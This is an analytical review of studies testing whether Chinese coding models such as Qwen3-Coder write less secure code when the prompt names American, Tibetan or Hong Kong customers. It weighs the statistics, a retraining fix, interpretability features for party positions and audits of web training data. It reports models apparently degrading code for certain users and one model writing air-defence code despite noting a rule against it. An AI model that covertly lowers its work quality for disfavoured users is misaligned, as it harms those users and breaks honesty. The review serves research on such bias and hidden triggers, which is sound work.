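One example resembles a spillover. When MiniMax M2.5 was asked for air-defence software, its reasoning included a rule against military assistance, but it wrote the code anyway. The program tried to load six packages that do not exist, and the scanner found more problems in it than in any of the model's other programs from that group of tests. But this was only one program, and its military purpose was relevant to the request.

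### How much weight the scores can bear

Five models, eight tasks, 27 phrases and two languages make 2,160 combinations, and the study had only 3,389 runs. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, so it probably ran most of the others only once. It scored 1,016 programs for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model. An even split over the 27 phrases would give seven or eight programs per phrase for each model. The prompt about a federal agency presumably had more, but 15 attempts at each of the four new programs would still give only 60.

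Neither the report nor its technical appendix gives error margins. In the webinar, a Booz Allen presenter said the firm's software extends a test when a difference appears, to make sure the finding is statistically significant. That procedure can increase false positives. If researchers add runs only to promising comparisons and stop once they reach significance, more than the intended 5% of comparisons with no real difference will appear significant.

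Booz Allen left 70% of runs unscored and attributes this to refusals, but refusals probably don't explain all of it. The average refusal rate across the five models was 35%, even on tasks chosen to provoke refusals. Some of the missing runs may have been code audits, which produce no program, or prompts in Chinese, which the published findings leave out. As with R1's refusals, the missing programs may have left different mixes of tasks in the groups being compared.

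Booz Allen published no results for the four neutral customers, which would have shown whether any added phrase makes Qwen3-Coder's code worse. Kimi's code did not get worse with the same extra words, and Claude's improved. This is some evidence against distraction as the explanation, because the distraction would have to affect Qwen3-Coder in particular.

Claude's improvement also suggests that a federal customer is a somewhat relevant detail. Federal software has to meet security standards, and the presenters thought that Claude wrote more code for the agency to meet them. That makes worse code from Qwen3-Coder more surprising. Differences in length also make the scores harder to compare, because a longer program has more places for a flaw. Booz Allen does not explain whether it adjusted for length or how it combined its three methods into one score.

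The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject. Help Net Security notes that it sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government, and the firm's report recommends banning Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure. This is a reason to want the missing figures, though it doesn't make the published ones wrong. The study justifies testing Qwen3-Coder more carefully, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is.

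### Would anyone write such a prompt?

Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that the prompts may have contained "unnecessary political or institutional keyword triggers". He thought a real government agent would be unlikely to tell a model that they worked for the FBI, and warned that such words may change the output. Booz Allen replied that adding specific context is a "best practice" in testing models. In the webinar, a Booz Allen presenter said that people do mention their customers, for instance when a start-up is writing software for a government contract.

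Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who found the study credible, gave Fox News a better reason to take such prompts seriously. Coding agents read a project's files themselves, and the licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it, so the model could pick up the customer's name without anyone typing it. But Heim thought the difference in security was probably "not that large in practice".

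Olejnik's objection is about how often the effect would cause harm. It doesn't weaken the experiment as a test of whether a topic word changes a model's work, because such a test has to add a phrase the task doesn't need. Olejnik also told Fox News that Booz Allen had published too little evidence to verify its causal claims, and the missing controls and error margins support that criticism.

### Hirundo's attacks on finished applications

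Hirundo's experiment, described in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026), avoids several of these problems. The company ran the model itself, so no hidden instructions from an online service could affect the answers. It used a compact version, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct. The model comes in several sizes (FriendliAI, *Qwen3 Coder 30B A3B Instruct*), and Booz Allen did not specify which one it tested, so the two studies may have used different models.

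Every request was for the same web service, in which users register, log in and store a secret. The task came from BaxBench, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar. BaxBench runs each application and attacks it with ready-made exploits. Hirundo counted an application as exploitable if at least one attack succeeded. This measure is stricter than counting a scanner's warnings, which can include flaws that no attacker could use.

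BaxBench's leaderboard scores only applications that pass a full check of their functions. A small model fails that check most of the time, so Hirundo instead attacked every application that ran, probably including some that were incomplete. If the customer's name affected how many features the model finished, it would also have affected how much there was to attack.

Hirundo changed only one phrase in the system prompt. It had the model build 190 applications each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy advocacy group. The neutral condition consisted of 190 applications with no customer named and 190 for a football fan club. Hirundo also built smaller sets with an added instruction about security. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) gives the rates behind the three gaps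 that Hirundo emphasises.

| Comparison | Flaw | Rates | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Any successful attack | 70% and 59% | 190 and 190 |
| Hong Kong group and neutral customers | Users can read each other's secrets | Nearly half and about a third | 190 and 380 |
| US defence contractor and neutral customers, with a security instruction | Any successful attack | 74% and 59% | 70 and 140 |

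The comparison of the two contractors is especially well designed because only the customer's nationality differs. Both customers work in defence, so neither the type of organisation nor the length of the phrase can explain the gap.

The test applied above to CrowdStrike's figures, adjusted for groups of unequal size, gives a z of about 2.2 for each of these gaps. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. But Hirundo had many gaps to choose from. Four kinds of customer make six pairs, and two kinds of flaw double that to 12 possible comparisons. The prompts with a security instruction add two more. Unless Hirundo chose its three comparisons in advance, each one is weaker evidence than it looks.

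Even so, the three gaps come from separate sets of applications, and all go in the direction the earlier studies suggested. Three such results in 14 comparisons would be unlikely by chance. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the customer's name affects this model's work on this task, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The true gap between the two contractors could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 percentage points.

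The result is much weaker evidence about other tasks. anoni.net reports that Hirundo chose this task because it had the clearest gap in a small sample of 11, so the average gap over ordinary programming work is probably smaller than the gap for this task. The choice does not bias the result for this task if Hirundo built all the applications in the table afterwards. If the table includes applications from the original sample, its gaps are also somewhat inflated.

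Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, accepts that the gap is statistically significant but points out that even the code written for the Chinese contractor was often insecure. An attack succeeded against 59% of those applications. Anyone using the model's code would need other safeguards, whoever the customer was.

### The security instruction

If a topic word works by suggesting a careless author, strong evidence of care elsewhere in the prompt should make the gap much smaller. With Hirundo's security instruction in the prompt, the gap did not shrink much, and the US contractor's applications were still exploitable about 16 percentage points more often than those for neutral customers.

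This is weaker evidence against quality matching than it first appears, because the instruction seems to have had little effect. The rate for the US contractor was 70% without it and 74% with it. We can't tell from a cue that doesn't improve the code how an effective cue would change the gap. An instruction also differs from a sign of careful authorship, such as a good set of tests, because careless programmers can receive security instructions too. In practice, asking this model for secure code did not protect the American customer.

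### What the retraining shows

Hirundo then gave the model extra training meant to remove its support for Chinese Communist Party positions while preserving its other abilities, a method Hirundo calls behavioural unlearning. On Hirundo's own set of 500 questions, the share of answers containing censorship, bias or propaganda fell from 46.6% to 4.0%, according to anoni.net. None of the three code gaps remained statistically significant. On ten other programming tasks, the retrained model produced working applications and exploitable ones about as often as the original.

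The retraining targeted political positions. If it really closed the gaps in code requested for American and Hong Kong customers, that would suggest that the two behaviours share a cause inside the model.

But a gap can lose statistical significance without disappearing. With 190 applications per customer, Hirundo would have missed a remaining gap of half the original size about four times in five. A better test is whether the gap shrank by more than chance would explain. Even if it fell from 11 points to exactly zero, z for the change would be only about 1.6, because both measurements contain sampling error. Chance would produce a change that large about one time in nine. Three such changes together would be more convincing. However, if Hirundo chose these gaps because they were significant in the original model, they would probably have looked smaller in a second measurement even without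 retraining.

One gap remained after retraining, as the model still wrote significantly worse code for the US defence contractor than for a neutral customer. According to anoni.net, Hirundo's interpretation is that the effect had moved from the country to the type of organisation. That is possible, since a phrase about defence work might affect code whatever the customer's nationality. The remaining gap also means that removing the political positions did not remove everything that made the code for the American contractor worse.

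A second retrained model would have made the experiment stronger, because further training on any subject might disturb a weak effect. Hirundo could have used the same method to remove an unrelated behaviour and then measured the code gaps again. If the gaps had closed in that model too, the political content of the first retraining would probably not have been the reason they closed.

Hirundo sells this kind of retraining, so it benefits both from finding the problem and from fixing it. It has published the retrained model so others can check the result. As of 1 November 2026, however, anoni.net had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

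Luria presents the experiment as the first proof that the vulnerability is in the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. There was already little doubt about this, because the model was downloaded and had no outside filter, like CrowdStrike's copy of R1. It is still unknown which stage of training produced the behaviour.

### A political feature inside Qwen and DeepSeek models

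Retraining changes many weights at once. A more precise approach is to find the part of a model's internal activity that corresponds to political positions and alter only that. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, by comparing it with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The researchers recorded the activity of both models on the same text and trained a program called a crosscoder to break that activity down into features, which are patterns that each respond to a particular kind of content. Most features could describe activity in both models. They reserved a small share for each model alone, so that those features would pick up what the other model lacked.

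One of the features exclusive to Qwen corresponded to Chinese Communist Party positions. The unaltered model refused to answer when asked about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the researchers amplified the feature, and gave a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. When they repeated the test with 30 prompts, the answers moved towards or away from the party's positions while remaining coherent. The corresponding change in Llama had almost no effect. Llama had a feature of its own for American exceptionalism.

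Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small Qwen base model that DeepSeek trained on text written by an updated R1. This is a different model from the large R1 that CrowdStrike tested. It never went through Alibaba's post-training for the chat model, so the feature probably came from Alibaba's pretraining, R1's text or both. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether such features result from explicit training or from the data.

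They did not measure code either, but their method would suit a follow-up to Hirundo's experiment. Researchers could check whether the phrase "a US defense contractor" activates the party feature in Qwen3-Coder, then suppress the feature while the model writes the application. If the gap closed and code for other customers stayed the same, the result would be much more direct evidence that political associations affect the code than retraining provides.

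A positive result is far from certain. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a Qwen feature related to Falun Gong, but changing its strength had no consistent effect on the model's answers. A model's internal representation of a sensitive topic can evidently have little effect on its answers by itself.

### Before and after post-training

Hirundo's model had been through both pretraining and post-training, as FriendliAI notes, and Booz Allen also tested finished models. Comparing a finished model's code for two customers can't show which training stage caused a difference. Removing the behaviour through unlearning can't show this either, because unlearning could weaken an association from either stage.

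Booz Allen has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. It says the likely sources of risk are training data shaped by China's internet and information controls, and the methods developers use to steer a model's answers. A Booz Allen presenter said in the webinar that the root cause was "hard to say". Heim told Fox News that deliberate triggers were "pretty implausible" and suspected a side effect of post-training, specifically fine-tuning in line with party positions.

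The presenters also described how such training could lower code quality. Given a plain coding task for a federal agency, some Chinese models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and then wrote worse code. This may partly explain the results for some models, but it does not account for the main result. Booz Allen could read the full reasoning of MiniMax, whose score rose by 20%, DeepSeek, whose score rose by 5%, and Kimi, whose score did not rise. It did not have the same access to Qwen3-Coder's reasoning.

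The uneven-data hypothesis explains the result for American customers less easily than the result for Tibet, because there is no obvious reason why public code written for American agencies or defence contractors would be unusually careless. The model might have learned to associate American customers with insecure code from hostile Chinese writing about the United States, or from news about hacked contractors. But several developers would have had access to such text, and their models behave differently. R1 reportedly wrote its most secure code for American customers, Kimi's code did not change for a federal agency, and Qwen3-Coder's got worse. Differences in post-training could explain this variation, but so could different mixtures of pretraining text or measurement noise.

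The closest available evidence on when in training such a difference arises concerns opinions rather than code. Bladon and Bent compared base models with their post-trained versions and saw the largest change in Qwen 2.5, an earlier model from Alibaba. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version was close to neutral about China, even though they describe its pretraining text as mainly Chinese. After post-training, the odds that the model would side with China were about 18 to 1 on average, and nearly 80 to 1 when the other country was the United States.

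Three other Chinese models ended up near neutral or somewhat unfavourable to China after post-training. Political post-training therefore seems to vary considerably between Chinese developers, and so do the effects on code in Booz Allen's results. Alibaba is the only developer whose models appear in both studies, and its models show the largest change in each. This is consistent with post-training causing the effects on code, but one developer's models can't establish the connection. Bladon and Bent also caution that a base model may have a bias that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

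The missing experiment would give the same paired prompts to the model before and after post-training and compare the security of the code it writes. As in the test suggested above for DeepSeek's base model, the prompts would have to name the customer in a comment at the top of an unfinished program. Researchers would need to use that format for both versions, because otherwise a difference in the security gap between customers might come from the format.

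If the base model already wrote worse code for the American contractor, post-training could not be the original cause. If the gap appeared only after post-training, the developer's work at that stage would be the likelier cause, but the evidence would be less conclusive. Pretraining might have created an association that affects code only once the model has learned to use information about the customer.

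The experiment would need to be larger than Hirundo's. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point gap between two customers, it would need roughly 290 applications that run for each customer. To show that the gap differs by 11 points between the base and post-trained versions, it would need about 590 such applications per customer from each version. Base models would probably need many more attempts to reach that number, since more of their programs would fail to run.

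A crosscoder is a less promising way of finding out when the model learned the association, because Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can work poorly when comparing a base model with its own post-trained version. Measuring the code directly avoids that difficulty, and both versions of Qwen 2.5 that Bladon and Bent used are public.

Even a clear gap in a base model would not confirm the first step of the hypothesis, that the pretraining text about American contractors or Hong Kong activists was worse or more hostile than other text. Willison (2025), discussing an essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, identifies closed training data as the root problem in judging Chinese open-weight models. Because Qwen's training text is not public, outsiders have to study public collections of web pages instead.

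## What audits of web data show about quality by topic, region and group

Researchers can use public collections of web text to check the first step of the uneven-data hypothesis, that the association is in the data. They have found large differences between topics, regions and groups, but most of their audits measured writing style or the pages that filters remove. None of the audits described here compared the security of programs that mention different places.

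### How developers filter web text

Most public collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Much of it is advertising, menus and repeated text, so developers filter it in stages. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the stages used to filter FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens. FineWeb's developers first removed adult sites and any page that a language detector scored below 0.65 for English. They then applied simple rules, such as removing pages where at least 67% of the lines have fewer than 30 characters.

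Many developers also use a quality classifier, a small program that scores each page. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one OpenAI used for its model GPT-3. They trained it on text they assumed to be good (Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit) and on random pages from Common Crawl. The classifier counts words and short phrases in a page and combines the counts into a score:

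P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the count of one word or phrase, each w is a weight learned in training, and b is a constant. Words and phrases that are more common in the good examples get positive weights. The rebuilt classifier put 91.7% of test documents in the right group. Its score measures only how much a page resembles the good examples, and the training included no information about whether a page is accurate or a program is secure.

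Newer classifiers use different examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated pages for educational value, and the developers trained a small classifier to imitate those ratings. At the stricter of two cut-offs, only 1.3 trillion tokens remain. A single classifier can influence several collections. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented language model, lists as sources both FineWeb-Edu and a second collection filtered by the same classifier.

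Filtering complicates the first step of the hypothesis because the model is not trained on the pages a filter removes. If a filter removes many pages about a region because they are poor, the remaining pages are better on average. A high removal rate is therefore not evidence that a model learned from bad text. But if the filter removes good pages by mistake, the training data contains fewer of the careful documents that could weaken a bad association.

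### Whose pages the filters remove

The broadest study of which pages filters remove is *AboutMe*, by Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024). They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and used those pages to identify each creator's interests, occupation and location. They then ran ten filters from earlier language models on another page from each site, some to judge quality and others to judge whether the page was in English.

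Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. Rules from DeepMind's Gopher model removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia, compared with 26% of those from Northern Europe. The language detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe.

Subject matter explains part of the difference, since 29% of the websites from Eastern Asia belonged to a low-scoring group of pages about products and equipment. But when Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and page length, Asia still scored lowest of any continent on every language detector. Some of the pages mixed English with another language. In others, the detectors misclassified English because it contained the names of products, people or places outside the English-speaking world, so a place name can contribute to the removal of even a well-written page.

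Removal rates also varied by occupation. A classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of home inspectors' pages when set to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages. Lucy and colleagues found that pages linked to less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower on the quality classifiers. They found no significant relationship between the scores of a country's pages and the size of its economy. They tested each filter separately, but developers apply several in sequence, so the combined effect could be larger or smaller.

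An earlier audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), found much larger differences between dialects. It studied C4, a collection whose makers removed every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. This filter removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled as African American English and 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. Many of the removed pages were harmless. In a sample of removed documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, and the rest included groups about medicine and law.

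The 42% figure depends on a classifier that was trained on tweets and is not very reliable on web pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used the same classifier on C4 and asked native speakers of African American Language to check some of the results. They found identifiable features of the dialect in only 23% of the highest-scoring texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The word list may therefore have removed less genuine writing in the dialect than the figure suggests.

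Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove texts labelled as African American Language than texts labelled as White Mainstream English. Of the texts left in C4 after filtering that the speakers judged to contain features of the dialect, 51% were probably not written by a native speaker. These included machine-generated text and advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. The speakers also judged that about a quarter of the texts they rated were stereotyping, but they agreed with one another on this no more often than they would have by chance.

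This is the closest any of these audits comes to showing that a group is poorly represented in the text a model is trained on. But it covers text written in a group's dialect, and *AboutMe* covers text written by people from a region, while a topic word in a prompt only mentions a group or place. Much of the web's text about Tibet or Uyghurs comes from journalists, governments and travel companies elsewhere, so an audit of authors can't show the quality of the text about those topics.

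### How much text there is about each region

Text about a region can also be scarce without being low in quality. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the region of each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual successor, using only web addresses. They could do so for about 26% of the documents. The largest combination of language and region, British English, had 1.33 billion documents, while Chichewa in Malawi had 546.

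Al Ghussin and colleagues also found that in 34% of the 5,954 combinations they studied closely, a single website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 combinations, one website supplied every document, and it was typically a multilingual portal or a "content farm" that mass-produces machine-translated pages. A spurious association could form under these conditions, because one bad site could supply most of a model's training text from a region. The researchers measured the amount and topics of the text but not its quality, so their results do not show that this has happened.

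### How quality filters change the mix of topics

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and personal blogs, to find out which subjects a filter favours. A large language model labelled sample pages, and small classifiers trained on those labels sorted the rest. They then ran FineWeb-Edu's quality filter and one from the DCLM project that selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

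| Topic | Share before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Travel | 3.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

The two filters differ in their effect on entertainment's share of the data, but both increase the shares of politics and religion and cut travel's by more than half. If pages about Tibet follow the general pattern, the filtered data would contain relatively more about Tibet's politics and religion and less about its hotels and trekking routes. That would change what a model associates with the name, even if the remaining pages are well written.

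FineWeb-Edu's filter works largely by selecting certain topics and formats. Wettig and colleagues trained small models on pages chosen by the filter, and others on random pages with the same mix of topics and formats. The random pages produced 84% of the filter's average improvement on nine tests. The figure was only 35% for DCLM's filter, so it must rely more on differences between pages of the same kind.

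The best mix of topics also depends on the test. To improve scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, the researchers' method raised the share of science and technology from 4% to 26%. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it cut the share to about 2%. A topic that a filter removes may just be of little use for the tests the filter's developers had in mind.

### Low-quality prose and insecure code

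Most of these audits rate a page as low quality if it does not resemble an encyclopedia, a news article or a textbook. Insecure code is a separate problem, since even a well-written tutorial can teach an unsafe database query.

Gururangan and colleagues found that quality scores can be a poor measure of competence. They scored 12,100 English-test essays that human examiners had graded, and the correlation between score and grade was only 0.12. The score depended far more on the essay question, and essays about whether advertisements exaggerate scored especially high. They also scored thousands of news articles and found no significant difference between reliable and unreliable outlets.

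Their main experiment used 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas tended to score higher, but the individual effects were modest. In a comparison of 968 schools that held other factors constant, a 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a degree was associated with a score about one point higher. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools. Topic had a larger effect here too: opinion pieces about Donald Trump and elections scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

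Informal prose could still matter for code if careless programmers also tend to write carelessly. In the Copilot experiment described earlier, misspellings in the prompt were associated with more flawed programs, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. Inferring the security of a region's code from the style of its web pages would require measuring how closely the two are related.

Audits of code are rarer. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examined The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training programming models. Most of its files come from projects that record every change. The researchers searched those records for later versions of each file and counted a change as a repair if its description contained a word such as "fix" or "bug".

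Of the 583 million files in the full collection, 17.3% had a newer version, and about 17% of those had received a repair. The collection therefore contains roughly 17 million files with errors that someone has already corrected elsewhere. Even in the smaller, cleaned version, 19,944 files, or about one in 4,400, had later repairs for publicly catalogued security flaws. This count is a minimum, because most insecure code is never listed in a public catalogue and many repairs do not mention a catalogue entry.

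A further 58% of the files in the full collection had never changed since they were created. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that few people ever used them, though they acknowledge that this is an inference. They did not break down their results by region or topic, and they note a lack of direct evidence that flaws in such collections make models write worse code.

Developers are under little pressure to look for such flaws. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of programming models, finds no widely adopted standard requiring the makers of training datasets to check code for known vulnerabilities. Models therefore learn from plenty of insecure code, but it is unknown whether that code mentions Tibet more often than, for example, Portugal.

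### Hostile contexts

The hypothesis also covers text that is hostile to a group or mentions the group alongside hostile acts. Dodge and colleagues measured something close to this in C4 by counting words with positive or negative connotations in paragraphs containing "Jewish" or "Arab". The positive share was 73.2% near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab".

A model built on C4 showed a similar difference. When the researchers asked it questions such as which of two women was a bad driver, giving only their ethnicities, its answers tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". This suggests a link between the text and the model's answers, but the comparison covers only two ethnic labels, and Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown that the text caused the answers. The gap in the text also varied by source, from 4.5 points in New York Times articles to none in Al Jazeera articles, so the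 choice of websites can change the association.

Some of the names in CrowdStrike's study appear alongside malicious software in security research. *Missing Link* (2019), a report by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes attackers who posed as journalists and charity workers and sent members of Tibetan groups links designed to install spyware on their phones. The lab's *Weaponized Words* (2025) describes a similar attack on members of the World Uyghur Congress, in which the attackers hid surveillance software in a copy of a genuine Uyghur-language text editor.

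Such reports are probably a tiny share of everything written about Tibetans and Uyghurs, but they could be a larger share of the text that mentions either group and also discusses code. That text is more relevant when a model receives a programming request, so the model might then associate the names with attacks on software.

It is less clear that this would make a model's code careless. The security reports are carefully written by professionals, and the malicious programs they describe may be competently made. A model imitating those programs would hide something harmful in code that works, whereas the faults CrowdStrike published look more like carelessness. No published experiment appears to have tested whether security reports about a group affect the code a model writes for that group.

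### How to check code that mentions a region

Researchers could use The Stack v2 to test whether programs that mention places such as Tibet are lower in quality. They would collect programs that mention a place or group, scan them for security flaws, and compare them with similar programs that mention other places or groups.

The researchers should search for names in the text of each file and in its project's description. They would have to discard irrelevant matches, such as the name of a Xinjiang city in a list of time zones. Labels based on where a file comes from would be less useful, since the model is often given the text without its source, and these labels can also be wrong. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that 15.5% of the files in the full collection had been copied between projects, and that for about two thirds of those, the collection listed a project other than the earliest one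 they could find.

Choosing the comparison programs is the hardest part. They should match on what a prompt would normally state, such as the programming language and the kind of application, but not on signs of the author's skill, such as the project's popularity. If most programs that mention Tibet are student exercises, a model could learn that association, and comparing them only with other student exercises would hide it. A second comparison that also matches on skill could then show whether the kind of author explains a gap in quality.

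Automatic scanners can check large amounts of code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) used Semgrep, which looks for patterns in source code and does not need a complete, working project. Because its rules describe code, the word "Tibet" in a comment should not affect the result, as it might with an LLM judge. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) combined two other scanners, one that matches patterns and one that also follows data through a program, to depend less on either. But scanners report suspected, not proven, weaknesses, and *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found that a leading scanner missed some flaws in programs written in Go. Security experts should therefore check a sample by hand, with the place names hidden.

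The audit would need a lot of code. Suppose that 20% of ordinary programs have a flaw and 25% of those that mention Tibet do. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,100 independent programs in each group. Files from the same project are not independent, because they share authors and habits. With m files per project and a correlation of ρ between them, the number needed grows by a factor of

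1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten files per project and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 4,000 files from 400 projects. There may not be 400 suitable projects that mention Tibet. Researchers should also search the full collection before concluding that code is missing. In an early version of their audit, Al Ghussin and colleagues found no text on many cultural subjects for the whole Caribbean, but only because they had used a small sample of the English documents.

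If programs that mention Tibet had more flaws, the first step of the hypothesis would hold for code in that collection. Even if they did not, an association could come from hostile or careless prose.

Outsiders can't run this audit for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-Coder, because they can't search the training text. Public collections are an imperfect substitute, because developers who start from the same web archive may end up with very different text, just as the two filters in *Organize the Web* produced different text. Developers may also add licensed or private material. Lucy and colleagues point out that makers of prominent commercial models often don't describe their filters in enough detail for others to reproduce them.

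Researchers could avoid this problem by studying a model with public training data, such as StarCoder2, an open-weight programming model trained on The Stack v2. They could measure the flaws in the training programs that mention each place, then give the model paired prompts naming the same places and check whether it writes its worst code for the places with the most flawed programs. A match would still be only a correlation, so to find out whether the training text causes the difference, researchers would have to change the text and train the model again.

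## Experiments on whether models learn which contexts signal poor work

Three research groups have attached labels to training text and checked whether a model learned what each label implied. The labels were not topic words, but the results are relevant to the second step of the uneven-data hypothesis, that the model learns the association.

### A marker that separates useful facts from junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can store. They invented biographies, each giving six details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models on them from scratch. Because they chose the details at random, they could calculate how much information a model needed to reproduce them. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one when it appeared 100 times. A bit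 is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

They then mixed the useful biographies with junk. One eighth of the training text described the people whose details were tested. The other seven eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, so each appeared too rarely for the model to store much about them. The table shows how much the models stored from the useful biographies, compared with a model trained on each fact 100 times with no junk.

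| Training text | Encounters with each useful fact | Useful knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Junk | 100 | As little as 5% |
| Junk | 300 | 33% |
| Junk | 600 | 67% |
| Junk | 1,000 | 77% |
| Junk, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 50% |
| Junk, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | 100% |
| Junk that repeats facts about 1,000 people | 100 | 100% |

The marker was a special symbol at the start of every useful biography. Nothing in the training text explained the symbol, yet with it the model stored about ten times as much from these biographies after seeing each one 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting Wikipedia's web address in front of every paragraph from Wikipedia. They argue that a model trained on text with such addresses would detect on its own which websites are worth learning from.

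The junk biographies had the same form as the useful ones, so without the marker, nothing at the start of a biography showed whether its details would come up again. Training on each junk biography probably shifted the model's parameters towards details that would never recur, at the expense of useful ones. Repetitive junk did no harm, presumably because the model soon learned it and its parameters then changed little.

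So a model can learn what an unexplained label predicts. But the junk in this experiment was as well written as the useful text, not careless or hostile, and differed only in how rarely its facts recurred. Allen-Zhu and Li also measured what the model had stored, not how well it works when a prompt contains the label.

The table also bears on a rival explanation, that the model was trained on too little text about a topic. If good documents about a place are rare and most of the surrounding text is junk, a model may retain very little of what they contain, without learning anything bad about the place. This could explain wrong answers about Tibetan history, but it's a poor explanation for insecure code, because a model can learn to write a safe database query from millions of programs that never mention Tibet.

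### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the name of the source website in front of each document. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work on ordinary text. Their main model, which had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained on the same amount of text without the names averaged 55.7%. Training without the names took 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

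The researchers then put a web address in front of the test questions. They used the addresses of 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site. The address did not change which answers were correct.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
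| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The same model scored four to seven points higher with one address than with the other. Of the training experiments described here, this comes closest to the effect that the uneven-data hypothesis predicts, because a few words before the same question changed the quality of the answers.

The harm from the bad address is less certain than the benefit from the good one. Gao and colleagues used 1,000 questions per test, so chance would typically move the gap between two scores by about two points. Chance matters less in the average over the four tests, which was 1.7 points lower with the 4chan address and 3.5 points higher with the Fact Monster one. If the scores came from separate sets of questions, z would be about 1.5 for the loss and 3.2 for the gain. The model presumably answered the same questions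 each time, which makes the comparison more precise, so the loss may well be real. But the researchers trained only one model of each kind, and a second might respond differently to the addresses.

A web address also indicates what kind of text follows. Fact Monster publishes short factual questions and answers, much like those in the tests, while 4chan publishes arguments and jokes. The model may have done better with the Fact Monster address because it recognised the format, not because it expected a careful author. Comparing a careful trivia site with a careless one would separate the two explanations.

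A web address at the start of a prompt evidently has more effect on a model that saw addresses in that position during training. Gao and colleagues chose a suitable address for each of ten tests, sometimes inventing the website. Adding these addresses raised the average score of the model trained with addresses from 56.7% to 57.2%, and that of the ordinary model from 55.7% to 55.8%.

Ordinary models respond somewhat to such cues. When the researchers let both models write freely, putting Wikipedia's address first made both models' text less toxic, although the effect was larger in the model trained with addresses. Unlike web addresses, topic words already appear inside ordinary documents, so a model can learn what kind of writing usually surrounds the word "Tibet" without special labels.

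The label doesn't need to mean anything, either. Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, so that all pages from one website still shared a label, and the model's average stayed at 56.7%. The average was 56.6% in another version, where a language model labeled each document with a topic of two or three words, such as "technology leader biography". Any label that groups similar documents therefore seems to help, and the name of a place or a group could work the same way.

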